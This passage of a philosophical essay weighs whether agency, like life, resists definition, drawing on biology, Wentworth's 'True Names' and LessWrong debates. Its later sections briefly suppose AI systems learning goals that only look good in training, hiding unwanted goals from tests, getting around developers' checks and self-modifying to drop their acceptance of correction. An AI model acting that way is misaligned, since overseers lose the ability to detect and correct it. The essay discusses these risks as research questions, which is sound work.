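The causal definition offers another answer to the charge of circularity. Researchers can change the effects of an organism's behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes in response. The evidence for a goal is then this response, not the organism's success. However, a bacterium with fixed responses would fail this test, so the definition might support the claim that foxes have agency but not the claim that all organisms do.

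DiFrisco and Gawne ask what the concept of agency explains that biologists could not explain without it. Ball replies that one could ask the same about the concept of life, since organisms consist entirely of interacting molecules. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that agency is unreal because it has mechanisms. But it shows only that the concept of agency is no harder to justify than the concept of life, and Szostak and others have argued that research can do without a definition of life. Ball hopes that agency will avoid the arbitrariness of definitions of life because it is rooted in observable behaviour, but the conflicting verdicts on the bacterium suggest that it will not.

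Biologists also agree on which reactions photosynthesis involves and how to detect them, whereas they have no comparable agreement about agency. *Is Life Just Different?*, a July 2026 *Quanta Magazine* essay sympathetic to the idea of agency, says that no proper theory of it exists yet. One of its examples of agency in evolution is an animal that tries a new food, which can change the selection pressures on its descendants. Biologists already study this as "behavioural drive", so it is unclear what the word "agency" adds. Henry Potter, who works on theories of agency, told the magazine that the main task is to develop ways of measuring agency's different dimensions. Doing so would begin a research programme and answer much of DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism.

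### Pairs of definitions

Several definitions of agency resemble a definition of life. The table pairs each with its closest match. The pairings are the author's own, and only the first two are close.

| Definition of agency | Closest definition of life | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance with norms (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Autopoiesis | The processes need not be chemical, and the system must regulate its interactions |
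| Anticipation built on autonomy (López-Díaz and Gershenson) | Autonomy with open-ended evolution (Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno) | An agent must anticipate, and open-endedness is a further capacity |
| Persistence with control (Tsiokos) | Autopoiesis, for persistence only | Control has no counterpart |
| The intentional stance (Dennett; Orseau and colleagues) | Definitions in which being alive depends on the observer | Orseau and colleagues provide a calculation |
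| Adapting to changed effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Supple adaptation, loosely | An agent need not keep producing new kinds of response |
| No counterpart | The NASA definition and other definitions by replication or evolution | None of these definitions of agency requires heredity |

The definitions in the first pair are similar because one grew out of the other's tradition. The causal definition and supple adaptation have separate origins, but both concern how a system responds to change, and applying either sometimes requires considering the process that produced an individual as well as the individual itself. Bedau counts a mule as alive because an evolving system produced it. Kenton and colleagues are stricter about a thermostat, attributing agency to the thermostat and its designers together rather than to the thermostat alone.

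Reproduction was never a condition of agency, so the debate over agency avoids one of the main disputes about life, which is whether something sterile qualifies. Control has no counterpart in definitions of life, and it adds a new dispute. A definition of life can ignore whether an organism affects anything outside itself, but a definition of agency has to distinguish what a system does from what merely happens to it.

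## Whether the history of defining life predicts the same for agency

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred definitions of life without agreeing on one, so it is tempting to predict that they will not agree on a definition of agency. Schoenmakers (2023), in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, describes an argument of this type about life alone, under the name "historical definitional pessimism". Because so many attempts to define life have failed, the pessimist infers that the next ones will probably fail too. Extending the prediction to agency takes more work, because the failures concern a different concept. The argument from precedent needs four premises:

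1. Researchers have tried hard to find a theoretical definition of life that they can agree on, and they have failed.
2. They failed mainly because life began as a folk concept, serves several disciplines, and has stubborn boundary cases.
3. Agency has the same features.
4. Nothing else about agency makes it much easier to define.

If all four are true, researchers will probably not agree on a theoretical definition of agency either.

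### Whether the two searches face the same obstacles

The weakest premise is the one about why the search for a definition of life failed, because nobody can rerun the history of biology to test it. Water had all the features that the premise gives as causes. It was an everyday concept, brewers and sailors used it for different purposes, and alchemists counted nitric acid as a kind of water. Chemists still found out what water is, so these features do not guarantee failure, and something else may have made life harder to define. Cleland argues that the difficulty comes from having only one example of life. If she is right, the history of defining life is much weaker evidence about agency.

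Life is also only one precedent. People have good reason to compare agency with life, because the two concepts are closely related, but a different comparison could lead to the opposite prediction. For example, in 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon gave the everyday word "information" a mathematical definition that engineers still use, although it leaves out what a message means.

Agency seems to share the three features. López-Díaz and Gershenson observe that researchers in biology, cognitive science, AI and philosophy use the word as if its meaning were obvious, yet have no consensus on when a self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI research and marketing, where people use the word often but inconsistently.

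Agency also has many boundary cases. *We are confused about agency* is a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In the comments, one participant listed about twenty candidates for agency and asked which ones qualified. In the replies, a self-steering rocket, an ant swarm and Amazon counted as agents, but evolution did not. The thermostat was at most a very weak agent, and treating the United Kingdom as an agent was only sometimes useful.

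### Machery's dilemma applied to agency

Machery argued that defining the folk concept of life is impossible and that defining a scientific concept of it is pointless. The first half of his dilemma readily applies to agency. People recognise, without consulting a definition, that a dog is trying to get through a door, and hardly anyone can state the conditions they use. But AI researchers lose little by giving up the folk concept, because they mainly want to know what a program will do.

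Machery's claim that different disciplines will arrive at different definitions was partly a prediction for life, but it already looks true for agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) says there may be no single correct notion of agency and different fields may need different ones. It notes that some biologists equate agency with self-maintenance, while some AI researchers extend it to thermostats. Its own concept is more demanding and requires an agent to model the world, compare the consequences of its options, and select the one that best advances its goals. But as with life, people in the same field also disagree. Orseau and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues all study AI, and their definitions conflict.

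Machery's conclusion that a scientific definition is pointless depends on having no way to choose between the candidates, but a stated purpose can provide one. Suppose developers want to know which programs will look for another method when someone blocks their current one. They could classify a hundred trained programs by each definition, block each program's usual method, and count how often each definition predicted the result. Astrobiologists cannot score definitions of life this way, because they have no confirmed alien organisms to test them on.

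However, alignment researchers have more than one purpose in defining agency. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, discusses the aim of building AI that increases people's agency and does not manipulate them. People's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, so it is hard to distinguish an assistant's advice from manipulation in a principled way. A definition that predicts which programs will get around a block would not help with this. Machery's problem therefore arises even within a single field, although researchers can still test a definition against each purpose.

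### Whether agency is a natural kind

Some contributors to LessWrong deny that agency is a natural kind. They think people and animals are bundles of impulses, habits and simpler biological processes, and that "agency" is a convenient summary of how such a bundle makes decisions. They compare this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that whether someone is the same person is really a question about other facts. Similarly, once we know how a program chooses its actions and carries them out, there may be nothing more to discover about whether it is an agent.

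This is close to Benovsky's argument about being alive, and it too overlooks the use of a category for generalising about many systems.

The same contributors worry more specifically that people who treat agency as a natural kind tend to see every real agent as an imperfect version of an ideal agent, which ranks all outcomes on a single scale and picks the action with the best expected result. One argument that agents should approach this ideal is that circular preferences lead to losses. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and three pennies less. If the need to avoid such losses pushed very different agents towards the same structure, it would be the sort of mechanism that holds a cluster kind together.

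But the pressure to avoid these losses does not force all agents into one form, because an agent can avoid them without ranking all its options. A person might prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and a good lawyer to a bad one, but have no preference between writing and law. If they only switch to something they strictly prefer, nobody can lead them from good writer to bad lawyer to bad writer.

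Other contributors replied that the ideal agent belongs to a theory of rationality, and that people can explain agency without mentioning an ideal agent. They also asked what "natural kind" meant. If it means a category that is useful in science, agency may qualify as much as many biological categories do. Agency could lack a sharp boundary and still be a cluster kind in Boyd's sense, so the better question is whether the properties of agents reliably occur together and why.

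Davoody Beni (2026) argues in *Agency as a functional kind* that agents form a functional kind, a group of things classed together by what they do, whatever they are made of. Their essential property, on this account, is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions, which roughly means representing what would happen if they did one thing or another. This property is meant to explain the other features of agents, and both natural and artificial systems can have it.

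The proposal would exclude the thermostat and probably include an assistant that can compare plans. It resembles the concept in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, a small sign of convergence. But modelling outcomes does not seem to explain having a goal. A program could predict the result of every move in a game and then choose one at random. This program would have Davoody Beni's essential property without trying to achieve anything, so the definition either counts it as an agent or needs a further condition about goals.

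*We are confused about agency* compares agency with life and draws a more hopeful conclusion. The title is a phrase people often use to argue for delaying AI until researchers have done more theoretical work. The author is about 65 percent confident that "confused" is the wrong word. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, but have many different mechanisms, which biologists understand to varying degrees. The author thinks agency is similar. Economics, statistics, game theory and computer science already describe much of agency, and the rest may be complicated rather than mysterious.

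One commenter objected that the same could have been said of biology before Darwin. Someone who had just learned Linnaeus's system for classifying organisms might have thought the confusion was over. The author answered that the theory of agency is probably more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, but admitted not knowing the history well enough to be sure. The objection is a good one, since people who lack an important concept usually cannot tell that they lack it. But Darwin's theory did not lead biologists to agree on a definition of life. A comparable breakthrough about agency might also explain a great deal without settling the dispute over its definition.

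Another commenter compared the theory of agency to physics before Einstein's theory of relativity resolved problems with older ideas about space and time, and suggested that the flaws in the theory of ideal agents are likewise clues to a better theory. The author saw no reason to expect one elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Someone replied that any such theory should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed. That requirement is reasonable, but as the author pointed out, it does not show that a theory meeting it exists.

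### More examples and more mathematics

The clearest difference between defining life and defining agency is the supply of examples. All known organisms share an ancestor, but people can build chess programs, robots and language-model assistants to very different designs. They can also copy a program, change one part and run it again, which nobody can do with the history of life on Earth.

These examples are not fully independent. Engineers borrow from one another, and language models learn from human writing, so assistants may have copied the features they share with people. The examples also raise a version of the circularity that Silverman and Bullock found in artificial life, because a program provides evidence about agents only if it is an agent. Tierra's programs were just as easy to copy and inspect, but they did not settle what life is.

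Researchers can partly avoid this circularity by measuring systems before deciding what to call them. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes a measurable condition on how a system processes information, which an agent would have to meet under a range of plausible definitions, without endorsing any definition itself. It then compares the memory and adaptivity of different systems over time. Such a test can rule systems out but can't confirm that any of them is an agent, so it could narrow the dispute even if it never ended it.

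Agency also has more developed mathematics. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum covers every possible outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is how much the agent values it. If one action gives a 70 percent chance of something worth 10 and otherwise nothing, its expected utility is 7.

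This formula describes what an agent should choose but doesn't identify which things are agents. Anyone can write a thermostat into it by assigning high utility to a warm room. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that traditional models place the agent outside its environment, where it can represent the environment in every detail and never has to reason about its own parts. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and its parts can change or work against each other. The mathematics therefore leaves out the boundary between agent and environment, one of the main things definitions of agency disagree about.

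Some participants in the LessWrong discussion thought this boundary exists only in our descriptions, a view close to the claim that agency is frame-dependent. Another replied that some boundaries are easier to defend than others. The bonds within a chair are much stronger than those between the chair and the floor, and far more information flows within each person's brain than between two people exchanging comments. Measurable differences like these give an observer a reason to draw a boundary in one place, though they don't make any boundary compulsory.

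### Whether alignment needs an exact definition

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that a rough understanding of agency will not be enough. He imagines developers who ask people to label outcomes as good or bad and then train an AI to produce the good ones. If people label some bad outcomes as good, the AI will learn to produce outcomes that merely look good. Even with perfect labels, the AI may learn a goal that matches the labels only in training. For example, evolution selected people for having children, but people use condoms to have sex without having children.

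Both problems are easy to miss until the AI pursues its goal very effectively. Wentworth explains this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In a well-known story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded weight instead, the factory made huge lumps of steel.

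Wentworth thinks the right mathematical concept can escape Goodhart's law. For example, engineers might try to stop a device from leaking a secret through its radio signal by making sure the signal has zero correlation with the secret, but the signal could still leak information. If the secret *X* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the signal is *X*², the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can tell whether the secret is 0. *Mutual information*, which measures everything that one quantity reveals about another, is about 0.92 bits in this case. If it were zero, an eavesdropper could learn nothing about the secret from the signal.

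Wentworth calls a formulation this robust a "True Name". If researchers had the True Names of "goal" and "optimiser", he argues, they could inspect a trained system for goals that its developers did not intend. The search for these True Names leads to other components of agency, such as world models. By his test, a formulation succeeds if proof and experiment both show that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect.

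Readers objected to the example because nobody can confirm from a finite number of observations that mutual information is exactly zero, and because two signals that are harmless separately can reveal the secret together. For instance, if the device's power use is a random bit and its radio signal shows whether that bit matches a secret bit, neither signal alone reveals anything about the secret, but an eavesdropper who has both can work it out.

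One reply is that small errors are tolerable if they stay small everywhere. Suppose a measure of how good an outcome is never differs from the truth by more than ε. If we choose the outcome with the highest measured value, it is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the measure can overrate the chosen outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. Goodhart's law becomes a problem when a measure is accurate for familiar cases but badly wrong for unfamiliar ones.

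Definitions of life fail in this way, working for dogs and oak trees but breaking down for viruses and programs. This did little harm in biology, because nothing was searching for the things that biologists would misclassify. Training an AI could amount to such a search. If developers keep modifying a program until a test no longer detects an unwanted goal, they may remove the goal or produce a version of it that the test misses. Alignment researchers therefore have a better reason than biologists to want an exact definition. But Wentworth's argument is about how useful a True Name would be, which doesn't make one more likely to exist.

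Others think a rough concept is enough. A participant in the discussion of *We are confused about agency* described agents as a cluster of systems that learn and plan to steer towards narrow targets. On this view, the cluster has edge cases like any other, and researchers should study the safety-relevant properties of particular programs instead of deciding which programs are agents. An exact definition would be essential only for safety plans that rely on one. Designing something that works predictably is also often easier than determining whether an arbitrary thing works. For example, programmers can write programs that they can prove correct, although no method can check every possible program.

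Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without the theory. Competitive markets and reputations led manufacturers to make good nails long before economists could describe markets mathematically. But he notes that people got markets and secret codes wrong many times before they got them right, and he worries that a failed attempt at alignment might look fine until it was too late to try again. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard future AI systems will work to get around people's tests and whether developers will notice failures in time, and the history of defining life provides no evidence about either question.

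### Four ways such disputes have ended

Disputes over definitions sometimes end, as one did when mathematicians proved that several definitions were equivalent. In the 1930s they wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable. To show that none could, they first had to define "mechanical procedure". Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on a notation for functions, while Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In 1936 Turing showed that the two definitions covered exactly the same calculations. This equivalence persuaded most mathematicians that the definitions matched the everyday idea of calculation, though no proof could show that they did.

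For agency, someone would have to prove that two definitions always pick out the same systems. The current definitions cannot be proved equivalent as they stand, because a single case on which two of them disagree shows that those two are not equivalent. The table summarizes the author's earlier verdicts on three cases.

| Case | Maintains itself by its own norms | Easier to predict by assuming a goal | Would adapt if its actions had different effects |
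|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Borderline | Not by itself |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, for its behaviour as a whole | Doubtful |
| Language-model assistant | No | Probably | Yes, for some decisions |

A more limited theorem might still establish that any system able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in the effects of its actions must contain a model of those effects. That would connect the causal definition to Davoody Beni's, at least for very adaptable systems. It would not cover the bacterium, so biologists who care about self-maintenance would have little reason to accept the result as a definition.

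The dispute over water ended with a discovery. The equivalent for agency would be a mechanism that researchers found in brains and programs of unrelated designs, and that explained why planning, persistence and flexibility occur together. It should also let researchers predict something new, for example that a program with the mechanism disabled would stop looking for other routes to its goal but keep its other skills. Such a discovery would probably overrule some current judgements, as chemistry did with nitric acid. Programs are easy to take apart, so this outcome is more plausible for agency than the precedent of life suggests. But several mechanisms may produce similar behaviour, in which case researchers would have discovered several kinds.

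People can also end a dispute by *decision*, as physicians did when they adopted brain death as their criterion for death. Astronomers voted in 2006 that a planet must, among other things, have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded Pluto. In both cases a profession had the authority to decide and a reason to do so. A government could declare that a program is an agent if it can operate other software without a person approving each step. This would settle which companies had to follow a rule, but it wouldn't help identify programs with unintended goals. A company could also avoid the rule by having someone approve each step without reviewing it.

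The remaining option is to *split the term*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats planets as an example of this, since the 2006 decision left astronomers with typical planets and dwarf planets. Researchers have begun to split agency too. López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four capacities, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) distinguishes what constitutes agency from whether it is moral or legal, whether it is individual or collective, and whether its bearer is human. It finds little dispute within its framework about whether agents can be non-human, but controversy begins when people connect that question to moral or legal status.

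Splitting would turn each column of the table into a separate concept with its own name. A biologist and an AI researcher could then agree that a bacterium has the first kind of agency and an assistant does not, without arguing about which is really an agent. This is the easiest way for the debate to end, because it needs neither a proof nor an authority. The hardest work would remain, however, because someone who wants to know whether a program is pursuing high marks would still need a reliable test for the relevant kind of agency.

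### How little duration proves

The age of the debate over life may seem to be evidence that it will continue. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last when we know only its age. It assumes that we are observing the thing at a random moment in its existence. If a debate has lasted *t* years and will last *T* years in total, the fraction *t*/*T* is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The debate ends within *s* more years if *T* is at most *t* + *s*, which means that *t*/*T* is at least *t*/(*t* + *s*). The probability of this is

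1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*) = *s*/(*t* + *s*).

The table applies the rule to the ten years from 2026. The result depends heavily on when we say the debate began. The modern debate over life could date from the first artificial life workshop in 1987 or from Schrödinger's account in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the effort to separate life's essential features from its accidental ones back to Aristotle.

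| Debate and starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Life, from Aristotle (about 350 BC) | About 2,375 years | 0.4% |
| Life, from Schrödinger (1944) | 82 years | 11% |
| Life, from the first workshop (1987) | 39 years | 20% |
| Agency, from *Defining Agency* (2009) | 17 years | 37% |
| Agency, from *Discovering Agents* (2022) | 4 years | 71% |

The last figure is not credible, because the rule gives young debates a high chance of ending soon just for being young and ignores everything we know about their subject. It also counts a debate as over if people lose interest without reaching agreement. The rule is most useful for showing how weak this evidence is. Even if we accept its assumptions, 39 years of disagreement about life is compatible with a one in five chance that the debate ends within a decade, and that estimate doesn't apply to agency.

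### What biology achieved without a definition

Biologists worked out how genes carry information, how cells make proteins and how species evolve without agreeing on what life is. Schoenmakers cites the ecologist Rob Hengeveld, who never felt he needed a definition of life when he studied ground beetles. Hengeveld adds that we can understand the origin of the Moon without defining the Moon. If alignment is like most of biology, researchers could make AI safe without agreeing on a definition of agency.

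But as Schoenmakers points out, someone studying how arctic foxes breed has no reason to ask whether foxes are alive, while someone trying to build a cell does have reason to ask whether the cell is alive. Alignment researchers are more like the cell builders, since they often study programs whose agency is in doubt.

Even near the boundary, biologists have made progress with loose definitions. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute wanted to find out how few genes a cell needs. They started with a bacterium that had 985 protein-coding genes and produced a working cell with 473. To decide which genes were essential, they needed some idea of what the cell had to do. They chose growth and division in the laboratory, so genes that would help a bacterium survive a drought were dispensable. Schoenmakers points out that they chose this criterion for a purpose and did not offer it as a definition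 of all life.

The researchers also found that they did not know what 79 of the cell's 473 genes did, even though the cell needed them. A loose definition can therefore draw attention to what scientists do not yet understand, which partly answers Cleland's worry that definitions make them overlook the unfamiliar.

Alignment researchers could similarly adopt a working definition in which a program pursues a goal if it adapts when its actions have different effects. They could then disable parts of a program to find out which ones it needs to adapt. They would learn something about how that program pursues goals even if not everyone agreed to call it an agent.

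Schoenmakers reports an objection from Alba Amilburu, Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo, who argue that definitions chosen for their usefulness cannot separate life from non-life or unify biology. Schoenmakers replies that biology has advanced without doing either. That is a good answer for biology, where a poor working definition usually leads to a wasted experiment or a missed microbe. But in alignment, a poor definition of agency could lead developers to release a dangerous program that had passed their tests. Schoenmakers discusses a related risk, that a narrow definition could lead researchers to overlook dangerous interactions between synthetic cells and their surroundings, and recommends that different groups use different definitions. Several tests of agency would likewise be safer than one, provided they do not all miss the same programs.

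Medicine is a closer comparison, because bacteria evolve resistance to the drugs people use against them. To deal with this, physicians need to know how a particular drug works and how bacteria escape it, and they have to keep checking whether it still works. They do not need a definition of life. Alignment may likewise depend more on narrower concepts than on a definition of agency. *We are confused about agency* suggests studying what it means for an AI system to reliably allow people to correct it, or to have knowledge that people can read.

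One commenter on that post doubted that researchers can separate these problems from the general one. An advanced AI might modify itself, and without a theory of minds, nobody would know which of its properties would last. Its willingness to accept correction would be of little use if it later removed that trait. Bacteria also change, but they don't deliberately redesign themselves, so the success of medicine is weaker evidence about AI systems that can do so.
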